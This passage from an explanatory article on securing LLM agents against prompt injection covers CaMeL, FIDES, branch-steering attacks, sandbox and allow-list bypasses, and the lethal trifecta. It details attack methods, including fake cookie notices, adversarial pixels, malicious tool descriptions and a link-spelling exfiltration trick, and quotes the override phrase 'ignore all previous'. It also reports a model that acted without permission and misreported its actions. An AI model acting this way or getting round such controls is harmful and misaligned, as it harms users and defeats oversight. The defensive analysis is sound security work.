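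In the travel tasks, by contrast, CaMeL blocked only one task, while ten plans failed on their own. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planning models to reduce such planning failures. Their experiment had no unprotected agent for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 22 failed plans were due to CaMeL rather than the model.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* does include that comparison, though for teams of agents and without policies. On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL inside each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The average loss was still substantial, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest, the 2026 models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Completion fell because the agents had to plan without seeing the data.

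Part of the difficulty is that a planner writing its whole program in advance must know the format of each tool's output, because the program has to extract values from it. An ordinary agent can look at the output first. The benchmarks' tool descriptions left the formats out, so the researchers had to add them before CaMeL performed reasonably. They regard this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools, but it would be harder for an agent that encounters new tools or websites as it works.

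### Planning for a screen the planner never reads

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an extreme case of this difficulty. They take a screenshot, choose a click or keystroke, and then take another screenshot. Foerster and colleagues (January 2026) had to replace that loop with a program written before the first screenshot. They also could not rely on policies. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but `click(x, y)` may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is at that position.

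Their method, Observe-Verify-Act, tells the planner to build its program from repeated groups of three steps:

1. **Observe.** The program asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, or reads the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A second quarantined call compares the description with a condition that the planner predicted, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns a fixed answer such as OK or FAIL.
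3. **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that answer. The branch may ask the vision model for a button's coordinates and click there.

One of the test tasks was to browse the natural products database on a medicines website. A simplified opening might be:

```
screen  = describe_screen()
on_site = verify(screen, "A website is open in the browser")
if on_site == "OK":
    box = find("the website's own search box")
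    if box: click(box)
    else:   click(find("a menu of categories"))
else:
    open_browser()
```

The real plan also tries several descriptions of the cookie button and checks after each click whether the screen has changed. Such precautions made the plans much larger. They averaged 213.3 lines of code, compared with 51.8 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and had about eight times as many tool calls as those plans. A version of CaMeL without the method produced plans that averaged 71.6 lines and had far fewer branches. Given three attempts at each of 60 tasks, it solved 11, while the version with the method solved 35.

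Foerster and colleagues also added the method to FIDES, where they had to let the step-by-step planner read the short answers from each verification. To limit how much information the planner could collect, they capped each run at 70 calls and each variable at five uses. FIDES solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt, and CaMeL solved 25. After five attempts, FIDES had solved 40 and CaMeL had solved 39.

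On 17 tasks, the unprotected agent used 1.8 million tokens, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. At commercial prices, CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07, excluding the vision model, which ran on the researchers' own machines. Foerster and colleagues state that the protected agents had five attempts at each task but don't say the same of the unprotected agent, so the multiples may overstate the extra tokens needed for a single attempt. This doesn't affect the ratio between CaMeL and FIDES, because both had five attempts.

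### One attempt or five

According to the study's summary, the method retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of work in real desktop programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved all 109 without isolation. With isolation, the agent solved 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) at least once in five attempts.

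Counting the best of five attempts assumes that something can recognise the successful one. Foerster and colleagues say this makes the figure an upper bound, and they suggest generating several plans in parallel and choosing among them. A benchmark can also reset the computer after each failed attempt, whereas an agent in a real office might send several wrong invoices before sending the right one.

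The researchers selected tasks that the unprotected agent had solved once. It would probably fail some of them on a second try, so comparing the isolated agent with a perfect score is a little harsh. However, the comparison also leaves out harder tasks that the unprotected agent could have solved with more steps, because the researchers limited it to 15 to save time and money. It succeeded on 37.7% of OSWorld under that limit, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

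The fullest test used UITars, a small open model, for perception. It covered all 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically:

| Tasks | Unprotected, one attempt | Isolated, one attempt | Isolated, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 that Claude had solved | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five |
| All 339, with UITars | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three |

The summary also claims an improvement of up to 19% for small models. This compares three attempts with isolation to one attempt without it. With one attempt each, isolation lowered the number of solved tasks from 60 to 51. The isolated agent also had an advantage unrelated to isolation, since a much larger model wrote its plans. (The 19% also includes 30 tasks that OSWorld can't score and counts as successes for every agent.)

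Losing nine of 60 tasks would be a small sacrifice for control-flow integrity, but 15.0% is a low score in absolute terms. Claude, which was more useful without isolation, lost most of the tasks on the first attempt when isolated. The study used models from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of what an isolated agent could do with the best models of late 2026. It does establish that an agent can operate a desktop without its planner ever reading the screen, which many would have doubted.

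### Will better planners recover the lost tasks?

Foerster and colleagues conclude that isolated agents should improve as reasoning models do, without any change to the design. They found that the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of vision model. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and none of the others solved more than 6. Agents with three very different vision models all solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of the 60 tasks after five attempts.

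The trend isn't consistent. GPT-5.1, which is newer than GPT-5, solved only six of the 17 tasks. GPT-5's lead also depended on repeated attempts. On the first attempt it solved three tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved five. Seventeen tasks are too few to rank planners reliably, and a planner that varies its plans has an advantage when it gets five tries.

Better reasoning may also fail to supply missing facts. On the medicines website, the link to natural products was in a list of drug categories that the agent could reach only through a page on drugs and medications. The titles of the site's search results didn't mention natural products. A person would find the page by clicking around, but a planner has to plan the route in advance. It may know the layout of a popular website from training, but it is unlikely to know how a small company's shared drive is organized.

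The opposite view is that data dependence sets a floor under the losses. The FIDES results allow a rough test, because they separate the cost of hiding data from the cost of enforcing policies:

| Model | Average completion, unprotected | Lost by hiding data | Lost by adding policies | Average completion, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 23.7 points | 10.6 points | 50.0% |
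| o1 | 84.0% | 6.4 points | 16.8 points | 60.8% |

The stronger model, o1, nearly eliminated the first loss, as the optimists would predict, but the second loss grew. A likely explanation is that o1 got far enough to make a forbidden call in tasks that GPT-4o had failed earlier.

Costa and colleagues calculate that, under their policies, a perfect planner should complete every data-independent task, which would be 56.2% of tasks in banking and 57.1% in Slack. With o1, FIDES scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so it had almost no room to improve. The match isn't exact, since a few data-dependent tasks succeeded by luck, such as the one involving the changed password. In the workspace and travel environments, the ceilings were 95% and 90%, while FIDES scored 64.5% and 68.0%, so better planners could still recover many tasks there.

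Both views therefore seem right about different tasks. Stronger models should recover most of the tasks that isolated agents lose through clumsy planning, but not those that a policy correctly refuses. The share of correctly refused tasks would be small for an assistant that mostly summarises and forwards documents, and large for one that pays bills according to instructions in files.

Foerster and colleagues reply that many tasks only seem data-dependent, and that a planner with enough checks and fallbacks can handle them. Their results support this for obstacles such as cookie banners and unfamiliar starting screens. But under the formal definition, a data-dependent task remains so even when the plan has branches. Branches let the agent complete more tasks by allowing untrusted data to determine which of the planner's actions it takes, and an outsider can exploit this through branch steering.

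More precise labels can reduce the number of tasks lost. In their tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues treated the body of every email as untrusted, whoever sent it. FIDES failed an AgentDojo task that asks for a password-reset link from the user's inbox because the planner couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Mail servers can often authenticate the sender's address, so an organisation could decide to trust instructions from a user's manager but not from strangers. The planner could then read the manager's email and fully carry out a task such as "Do what my manager's email asks". However, anyone who took over the manager's account would gain the same authority over the agent.

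## Attacks that the design still permits

Capability isolation depends on several assumptions. If the design assumes that only a manager writes from the manager's email account, an outsider who takes over that account can control the agent without defeating any of its safeguards. Designers also assume that an attacker needs a forbidden tool call to do serious harm, and that the user would accept whichever branch of the plan the agent takes. They trust the tool descriptions, the labels, the interpreter and the planner as well. When one of these assumptions is false, only some of the guarantees still protect the user.

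### False text in a permitted reply

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three emailed quotes for office chairs. One supplier has hidden text in its email that makes the quarantined model overstate the other two suppliers' delivery times. The planner's program runs exactly as written. It fetches the emails, has the quarantined model compare the quotes, and shows the user a comparison with false delivery times.

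Policies on tool calls miss this attack because the agent makes no suspicious call. In the formal model that Costa and colleagues use, the planner can query a model, call a tool, or finish with a reply to the user, and the false text is in the reply. A developer could write a policy for replies too, but the tags would be little help because they record where text came from and who may read it, not whether it is true. The user is allowed to read all three emails, so a check on readers passes. A policy that refused text from untrusted emails would block the false comparison, but it would also block every other summary of outside mail.

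The user may then reply, "Order from Rowan." This is a new request from a trusted user, so the agent treats the choice of supplier as trusted. No interpreter can track Rowan's influence on the user's judgement, so an attacker who can't make the agent place an order may still be able to persuade the user to request one.

Tallam and Miller describe a cruder version, in which a PDF contains an instruction, styled as a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. A summary may repeat the instruction, and the user may follow it. They recommend auditing every reply for suspicious links, phrases typical of injections, and contradictions with the user's task. As evidence that models can do this, they cite accuracy above 90% on MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. This evidence is weak because MNLI doesn't test attacks.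 The auditor would also have to read the emails to tell that Rowan's comparison was false, which would expose it to Rowan's hidden text.

Dividing the work limits the damage more reliably. As in the map-reduce pattern, a separate quarantined model could read each email and return only a price and a delivery date, and ordinary code could put the answers in a table. Rowan could still lie about its own chairs, as it could to a human reader, but it couldn't change its competitors' figures. This works for facts that fit into a table, but with a prose summary of a long discussion, the user has to trust the quarantined model or read the originals.

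### Choosing the wrong branch of the right plan

In branch steering, an attacker uses a false observation to make the agent take a harmful branch that its plan already contains. For example, a company might let an agent pay overdue invoices immediately and send the rest to a manager:

```
overdue = quarantined("Is this invoice overdue?", invoice, type=bool)
if overdue: pay_now(order.supplier, order.amount)
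else:       request_approval(order.supplier, order.amount)
```

The supplier and the amount come from the company's own records, so an outsider can't change them. But a supplier who falsely writes "overdue" on an invoice gets paid without the manager's approval.

A policy can stop this if the tags follow the program's decisions as well as its data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which develops machine-checked security definitions for agents, uses a branching plan to show that tagging data alone is not enough for every plan. CaMeL's interpreter also passes a condition's tags to the steps inside the `if`, so a policy could refuse `pay_now` because an untrusted invoice led to it. But that policy would also refuse to pay invoices that really are overdue, which the branch was meant to pay.

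Agents that operate a computer through its screen face this problem throughout a task. In the desktop study by Foerster and colleagues, about three in five plan branches depended on a quarantined model's output. A policy that blocked every action chosen this way would leave the agent unable to do much.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two attacks on such agents, one of which places a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks routinely include a step that looks for a consent button and clicks it, so the vision model finds the fake button, and clicking it takes the agent to the attacker's site. The attacker doesn't have to give the agent any instruction. The plan can't require the notice to belong to the right page, because the planner doesn't know in advance which page will be on the screen. Each later step that looks for a cookie notice gives the attacker another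 chance.

The other attack alters the pixels of an advertisement. On a medicines website, it made the vision model return the position of a particular drug instead of the link to the natural products database. Its output included a plausible reason, that the drug was a natural product. The researchers used a small open model whose internal calculations they could inspect, so this demonstration is weaker evidence about closed models.

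Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this a worst case, but it is plausible because a website supports a limited number of tasks and its owner can see which routes visitors usually take. The researchers also told the planner to include standard routines such as cookie handling, which made its plans more successful and easier to predict.

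### What a click tells a policy

A call such as `click(412, 230)` contains only a position, so a policy can't determine from the call what the click will do. The tags can't separate safe clicks from harmful ones either, because the position normally comes from a model that has looked at the untrusted screen. A policy that required trusted coordinates would therefore block nearly every click, and without that requirement it would allow nearly all of them.

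To judge a click, the host would have to translate it into a meaningful action, such as "submit this payment". Foerster and colleagues leave this translation to future work. It is difficult because it depends on the contents of the page, and an attacker may have written some of them. In a browser, a system called ceLLMate instead checks the web requests that follow a click, since each request includes its destination. Foerster and colleagues think this method would be hard to extend to whole desktops, where clicks also go to ordinary programs and system dialogs that have no common protocol to intercept.

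### Two checks on what the agent sees

Without useful policies, Foerster and colleagues tried redundancy, comparing the vision model's answer with a second source. If a check detects a likely attack, the agent stops and gives the user a record of the run.

In their first check, DOM Consistency, a separate model compares the proposed click with the original instruction and the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured description of a page. Simple advertisements appear in the DOM inside a frame labelled "Advertisement", so a cookie button in that frame is suspicious. Their stronger check, Multi-Modal Consensus, adds another model that compares the vision model's answer with the screenshot. This check relies on the finding that an image designed to fool one model often fails to fool a different one.

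| | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notices flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless browser tasks with a false alarm | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Other harmless tasks with a false alarm | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The top row doesn't show which check is better, because the checks were tested on different versions of the attack. The version used for DOM Consistency was a simple advertisement, for which the attacker supplied only an image and a link. Foerster and colleagues write that the check blocks this version, although it flagged only six of the ten runs.

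One attack on Multi-Modal Consensus used an advertisement that contained the attacker's own page code. This format lets the attacker write part of the DOM, and a cookie frame replaces the "Advertisement" label. DOM Consistency fails here because it treats the DOM as independent evidence, even though the attacker wrote the relevant part.

Multi-Modal Consensus also has the screenshot, but the checking model could not reliably distinguish fake cookie notices from real ones. Real cookie notices caused all but one of the false alarms. In the other, DOM Consistency misclassified a spreadsheet cell as a malicious overlay. Stricter instructions would catch more fakes but also stop more harmless tasks. The pixel attack got through even when the researchers set the check to favour security heavily. The attack had made the vision model's answer fit the instruction, so the checking model had no obvious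 mismatch to find.

These samples are small, and the false-alarm counts include any alarm in five attempts at a task. On the first attempt at the eight browser tasks, DOM Consistency raised no false alarms and Multi-Modal Consensus raised two. On 17 tasks, DOM Consistency roughly doubled CaMeL's cost, to $11.57, and Multi-Modal Consensus more than tripled it, to $18.37. Both checks rely on models that read content an attacker may control, so they can make branch steering harder but can't rule it out.

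Some of the failed attacks point to a simpler defence. The simple advertisement failed when a plan searched specifically for a button, because the attacker had supplied only a picture of one. A plan can set such a restriction in advance, without relying on a model to recognise the attack.

### How far the plan confines the attacker

Foerster and colleagues reply that branch steering is still much weaker than an ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can only manipulate actions that the plan already contains. They compare what different attacks would require:

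| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | Observations to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A search for a common element, such as a cookie notice | One |
| Make the task fail | A search that can lead to a dead end | One |
| Redirect a payment | A payment step | At least two, such as the recipient and the confirm button |
| Steal data | A step that reads data, followed by a step that sends it | At least two, one for each step |
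| Run an action missing from the plan | Not possible | None would be enough |

To redirect a payment, the attacker also needs the agent to be logged in to the payment service at the right moment, which the attacker can't observe directly.

The reply is persuasive for browsing tasks, because an agent looking up a medicine has no payment step to misuse, whatever the page shows. But Foerster and colleagues also say that plans that read data and then send it are uncommon outside narrow uses, which seems too optimistic for office assistants. The request about Bob's document requires such a plan, and an attacker who can edit the notes can falsify both the document's name and the address.

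When the agent emails a document through an email tool, a policy can check the recipient, but when the agent clicks through a mail program instead, the policy can check only screen positions. Confining the agent to planned actions also offers less protection when one of those actions is a click, since a single click can do almost anything the program on the screen allows.

A follow-up study, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026), measured the problem on a larger scale with STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in nine domains. Branch steering succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents with a plain Dual LLM design. Isolation alone therefore made little difference against branch steering, a kind of attack it leaves open, though it has had good results against other injections.

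Zingrillo and colleagues propose a design called COBRA. Before the run begins, it limits which parameters each branch may use and which destinations it may reach. For example, it might bar the branch that closes a cookie notice from leaving the current website, which would stop the fake notice from sending the agent elsewhere. Such a limit wouldn't prevent the pixel attack on the medicines website, where the right and wrong links both led to pages on the same site. A tighter limit could name the exact page, but the planner would have to know that page in advance.

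### When trusted inputs don't deserve trust

The attacks above begin with text or images that the system correctly treats as untrusted. Others begin with something it trusts.

A malicious tool description can reach the planner directly, as QuickRide's did in the attack on IsolateGPT. Suppose an attacker writes a calendar tool's description so that it requires a confirmation email to the attacker's address for every booking. The planner may include that email in its program. Nothing the agent reads during the run changes the program, so the program satisfies control-flow integrity as the designers define it.

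A check on sources would probably fail too, because the planner has written the attacker's address directly into the program. An interpreter that attributes such values to the user's request will tag the address as trusted. A check on readers would still protect private files, because the attacker isn't among their permitted readers. But it wouldn't stop the email if the message contained only unrestricted data, such as details the planner copied from the request.

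ACE avoids this attack by hiding app descriptions from its first planner. The AgentDojo results for FIDES and CaMeL don't measure the risk, because the benchmark's attacks are placed in the data that tools return.

The user's message can also carry an attack. Tallam and Miller warn that an attacker might persuade a user to submit a malicious prompt, for instance through phishing. They suggest screening each request for links with a bad reputation, phrases such as "ignore all previous", and statistically unusual text. This screening could stop crude attacks, but, like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke, it is vulnerable to adaptive attackers. If the host could identify which text the user had pasted, it could instead hide that text from the planner, as it does with an email.

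Wrong labels are hard to notice. A company might label its customer database as trusted because only employees can open it, and forget that its website's sign-up form also writes to it. An outsider could then enter a prompt injection as a company name. FIDES would show that text to the planner. CaMeL's planner wouldn't read it, but a policy would accept an email address from the same database as trusted.

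A label that is too loose can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it because, unlike one that is too strict, it doesn't block people's work and cause complaints. Labels can also disappear in storage. If an agent saves a summary of an outside email in the user's notes, and the notes app doesn't store labels, the agent may later treat the summary as the user's own writing.

The interpreter and the policy code can also contain bugs, such as CaMeL's string-template bug. Unlike a model's occasional mistake, a bug of this kind may let an attacker succeed every time, but developers can fix it permanently once they find it.

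Tallam and Miller recommend formally modeling CaMeL's interpreter and policy engine in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) and proving that secret inputs can't affect public outputs except through approved channels. They cite the verified C compiler CompCert and the verified operating-system kernel CertiKOS as evidence that this is feasible for complex software.

Such a proof would cover the interpreter's rules but would have to assume that the labels are correct and that the tools do what their developers claim. For example, if an email tool automatically copies everyone on the original thread, a policy might approve a message to one person that the tool then sends to five.

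### A planner that exceeds its instructions

The planner can cause harm without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trusted, models can misinterpret a request or make unnecessary tool calls, with consequences similar to an attack's.

A recent case shows that capable models have this problem too. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when this could be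 unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* adds that the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects.

These accounts don't give failure rates or describe the test environment, so they can't show how the model would behave as the planner in CaMeL or FIDES. A leading developer considered the behaviour serious enough to cancel a release, but none of the accounts attributes the behaviour to a prompt injection.

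Suppose a similar model is the planner in an isolated system, and a user asks it to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The planner writes a program that drafts the reply, sends it, and refunds the customer. Control-flow integrity holds because the planner has read only trusted text and the interpreter follows the program exactly, even though the user asked only for a draft. The property guarantees that an outsider hasn't changed the plan, but the plan matches what the user wants only if the planner has understood the request and kept to it.

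Tags on sources don't detect this either, since the customer's address and the refund amount both come from trusted records. A policy still works if its decision doesn't depend on the planner's good judgement. For example, if every refund needs a manager's approval, the refund waits for the manager regardless of why the planner requested it. Withholding the refund tool would prevent the refund altogether. The email, however, passes an ordinary policy, because the customer is a legitimate recipient and the reply contains nothing private. The user is protected only if somebody has written a rule that separates drafting from sending.

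A policy written for each task could make that distinction. But if the same model both plans and writes the policy, as in Progent's main tests, it could wrongly decide in both roles that a complaint calls for a refund. Fixed rules avoid this, and so would a policy checked by the user, unless the user approves it out of habit.

Making the planner more cautious also has a disadvantage. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

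Blocking calls creates a risk of its own, because a persistent planner might use the refusals, and any reasons given for them, to find a gap in the rules. For example, if a policy blocks emailing a report to an outsider, the planner could put the report in a shared folder and send the outsider a link, which would work if no policy covered the folder. The host could reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts, or by stopping the run and asking the user after a refusal.

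Isolation helps more dependably when a planner misreports its actions. The host runs every tool call, so it can keep its own record and show the user which emails and payments the agent sent, without relying on the model's account. But the record has only as much detail as the calls themselves. It can include an email's recipient, but for a click it may include only a screen position, and for a script only the command that started it.

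## Isolation in deployed agents

CaMeL and FIDES need labels on the data and a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work for a product team. Coarser limits are easier to adopt. A developer can restrict which capabilities an agent combines in one session, or sandbox the program that runs it, without tracking data from one step to the next.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

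- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

An agent with all three properties can read the attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one property prevents this attack. External communication includes loading images from an attacker's server as well as sending email. Willison was especially worried about users who connect tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools. A single set of tools can also have all three properties. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues, which anyone can write. It also let the agent open private repositories and publish their contents in a pull request (a proposed code change).

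Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. The Rule of Two covers more than data theft, because B includes systems as well as data, and C includes any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file.

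In ordinary use, an email assistant, a coding agent and a browser agent each have every property on both lists:

| Agent | Text outsiders can write | Private data or sensitive systems | Ways to act or communicate | One way to remove a property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Incoming mail | The inbox | Sending mail | Read mail only from trusted senders |
| Coding agent | Public issues, web pages | Private code, production servers | Running commands, posting comments | Filter everything it reads by author |
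| Browser agent | Web pages, product reviews | Logged-in accounts | Clicking, filling in forms | Use a browser with no saved logins |

Each remedy in the last column makes the agent less useful. The email assistant can't answer a new client, and the browser agent can compare office chairs but can't order one from the user's account. Meta also suggests letting the email assistant read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This limits property C without removing it, and someone still has to decide which recipients to trust.

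An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. That protects the internal data from theft, but any injection from the web is still in the model's input, so an attacker could use the agent to damage those systems unless it also loses the ability to change them.

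### Attacks with only two properties

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel called both frameworks helpful for limiting damage but said research had already shown that attacks can work with only two of the properties. The article doesn't cite the research. Published cases support his claim for some kinds of harm, but much less for data theft.

Destructive attacks are the clearest example of attacks the trifecta doesn't cover. If a web page contains instructions to delete the user's files, an agent can follow them without sending anything out. The Rule of Two covers this attack because the files are a sensitive resource and deleting them changes state.

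But the Rule of Two also has a gap. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as "safe". That combination can cause harm even without private data. In WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, for example, the attacker sometimes tries to make the agent post phishing or harassing comments on Reddit. Whether the rule applies to this case depends on whether the user's Reddit account counts as a sensitive system. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of an injection, and says that it doesn't cover spam or misinformation in the agent's replies.

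An agent that can read private data and send messages can leak that data even without an attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. The agent may answer Marco's question using Priya's email. If each email had a label listing who may read it, a reply based on both emails would be readable only by Alex, so the software would block the agent from sending it to Marco.

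Several of the data thefts collected in Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* involved all three properties, but the third, a way to send data out, was easy to overlook. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could send the attacker a link to the user's files. In Notion, the agent's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a hidden instruction in a PDF could make the agent put a client list into an address on the attacker's site and "search" for it.

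Fogel is therefore right that an agent with two properties can do harm. For theft, the more common problem in these cases was that the designers had left a way for data to leave the product.

### Four controls around the agent

The usual controls on deployed agents each check something different:

| Control | What it checks | A misuse it stops | A misuse it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Which files and connections the agent's program can use | Reading passwords outside the project folder | Emailing out a file the agent is allowed to read |
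| Network allow-list | The destination of each connection | Uploading files to an unknown server | Uploading them to the attacker's account on an approved service |
| Short-lived credentials | Whether the agent's access is still valid | Using a stolen access key a week later | A harmful request made before the key expires |
| Policy engine at the tool layer | The tool and its arguments | Deleting a repository when no rule allows it | Private text in an email to a permitted recipient |

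An email assistant taken over by a prompt injection could send a salary file to an outsider with its ordinary email tool. The sandbox permits the tool, the connection goes to the company's own mail server, and the credential is valid. Only the policy engine can stop the message, and only if its rules cover the recipient or the contents.

Sandboxes work best when the operating system enforces them. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its file viewer from opening certain files. In an attack that Willison describes, Gemini got around this by reading one of those files with a shell command. A sandbox enforced by the operating system could have blocked both routes. But McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, points out that a sandboxed agent with secrets and internet access can still leak the secrets. Fogel describes attacks in which the agent's output changed the boundaries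 of its own sandbox, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the sandbox's settings.

Willison's notes describe several failures of network allow-lists. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, but one of them hosted Anthropic's own service, so a prompt injection could supply the attacker's access key and have the agent upload files to the attacker's account. Antigravity's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Researchers bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted.

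Restricting whole addresses is stricter, but Anthropic's first attempt had a loophole. Claude's web-fetching tool could visit only addresses that came from the user, from search results, or from pages it had already fetched. A researcher exploited the third source by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. The researcher used the site to instruct Claude to find the user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name, which left the name in the site's records. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

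Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. A stronger measure is to keep the credential away from the agent and have a separate program add it to each request. McKerchar warns that if the agent still writes the rest of the request, it can direct the request, with the credential attached, to an attacker's server. He recommends tools with a fixed destination and format, so the agent can supply only a few parameters. Even then, a hijacked agent can misuse the tool without learning the credential.

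Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Their top priority is to block every tool call that no rule permits, and they recommend the policy engines Cedar and Open Policy Agent for this. Such an engine can protect the salary file if it has the right information. In Microsoft's prototype for Teams, a policy looks up a channel's members before the agent posts there. If the message comes from an untrusted context and some members aren't among its permitted readers, the policy prompts the user. That check requires a label on the message, which an ordinary policy engine doesn't have.

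### Limiting a browser agent

Browser agents can have all three properties with only simple tools such as clicking and typing. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. A user asked the agent to investigate a GitHub issue, which contained instructions to get the user's private email address from their Hacker News account and send it to the attacker's site. Forbidding the agent to navigate directly to Hacker News wouldn't reliably prevent this. When Meng and colleagues tried that restriction on another agent, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

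Their system, ceLLMate, checks web requests instead of clicks. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches its requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The website or another trusted party also supplies policies for these actions. If a user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for at most $50, ceLLMate works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request, without any web content, and predicts which sites the task needs. The agent can't act on unrelated sites.
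2. The model selects the smallest set of policies that covers the task and fills in the $50 limit.
3. The user confirms or corrects the policies.
4. When the agent tries to place an order, a browser extension compares the total on the checkout page with the limit and allows or blocks the request.

A limit on each order would still allow two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count the orders.

Three models from 2025 selected the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in every category. On shopping tasks where they also had to fill in a value, they got everything right 81% to 97% of the time, so the user's confirmation matters. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that imitated a completely hijacked agent pursuing each of 12 goals on GitLab, such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens. CeLLMate blocked all 12. In a separate test, it made page navigation 7.25%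 to 15% slower.

All 12 goals required an action that the policy prohibited. The test therefore shows that the extension enforces its rules, but it doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do without breaking them. For example, the policy allowed the agent to comment on GitLab issues, and ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments.

Meng and colleagues also claim that ceLLMate blocks branch steering because it never relies on the screen to interpret an action. But ceLLMate can't stop an attacker from steering the agent to the wrong one of two permitted actions on the same site. A COBRA rule that keeps the agent on one website has the same limitation.

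Chrome's agent uses a coarser method that doesn't need sitemaps. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes limits based on origins, which are roughly individual websites. Each task has a read-only set of origins and a writable set, where the agent may also click and type. A separate component that receives no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocer's site writable. Google's first version tracked only the writable set.

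This design should stop the Operator attack, since neither Hacker News nor the attacker's site is relevant to a GitHub issue. It offers much less protection when the agent uses webmail, because the malicious email, the private messages and the send button are all on the same origin.

Chrome also has a User Alignment Critic, a model that can veto each action the planner proposes. Parker says that Dual LLM and CaMeL partly inspired it, but Chrome's planner reads untrusted pages, which both of those designs prevent. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so it isn't directly exposed to web pages, but its decision is still a model's judgement. Ordinary code handles some narrower checks, such as restricting web addresses written by the model to known public ones and asking the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites.

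*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same critic and origin limits for companies that use Chrome. Administrators can also apply an employee's access rules to that employee's agents, so someone who isn't allowed to export some data can't get it through an agent.

### What products had adopted by autumn 2026

McKerchar writes that no mainstream agent harness, the software that runs a model with its tools, has adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM, and names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. SC Media reprinted the text as a sponsored article in August 2026, and the security company Sophos also published it on its own site.

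This was out of date by August as a general claim about agent frameworks. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Once a developer turns it on, FIDES by default stores untrusted tool results in variables and has a quarantined model without tools process them. Microsoft says that agents set up this way support the Dual LLM pattern.

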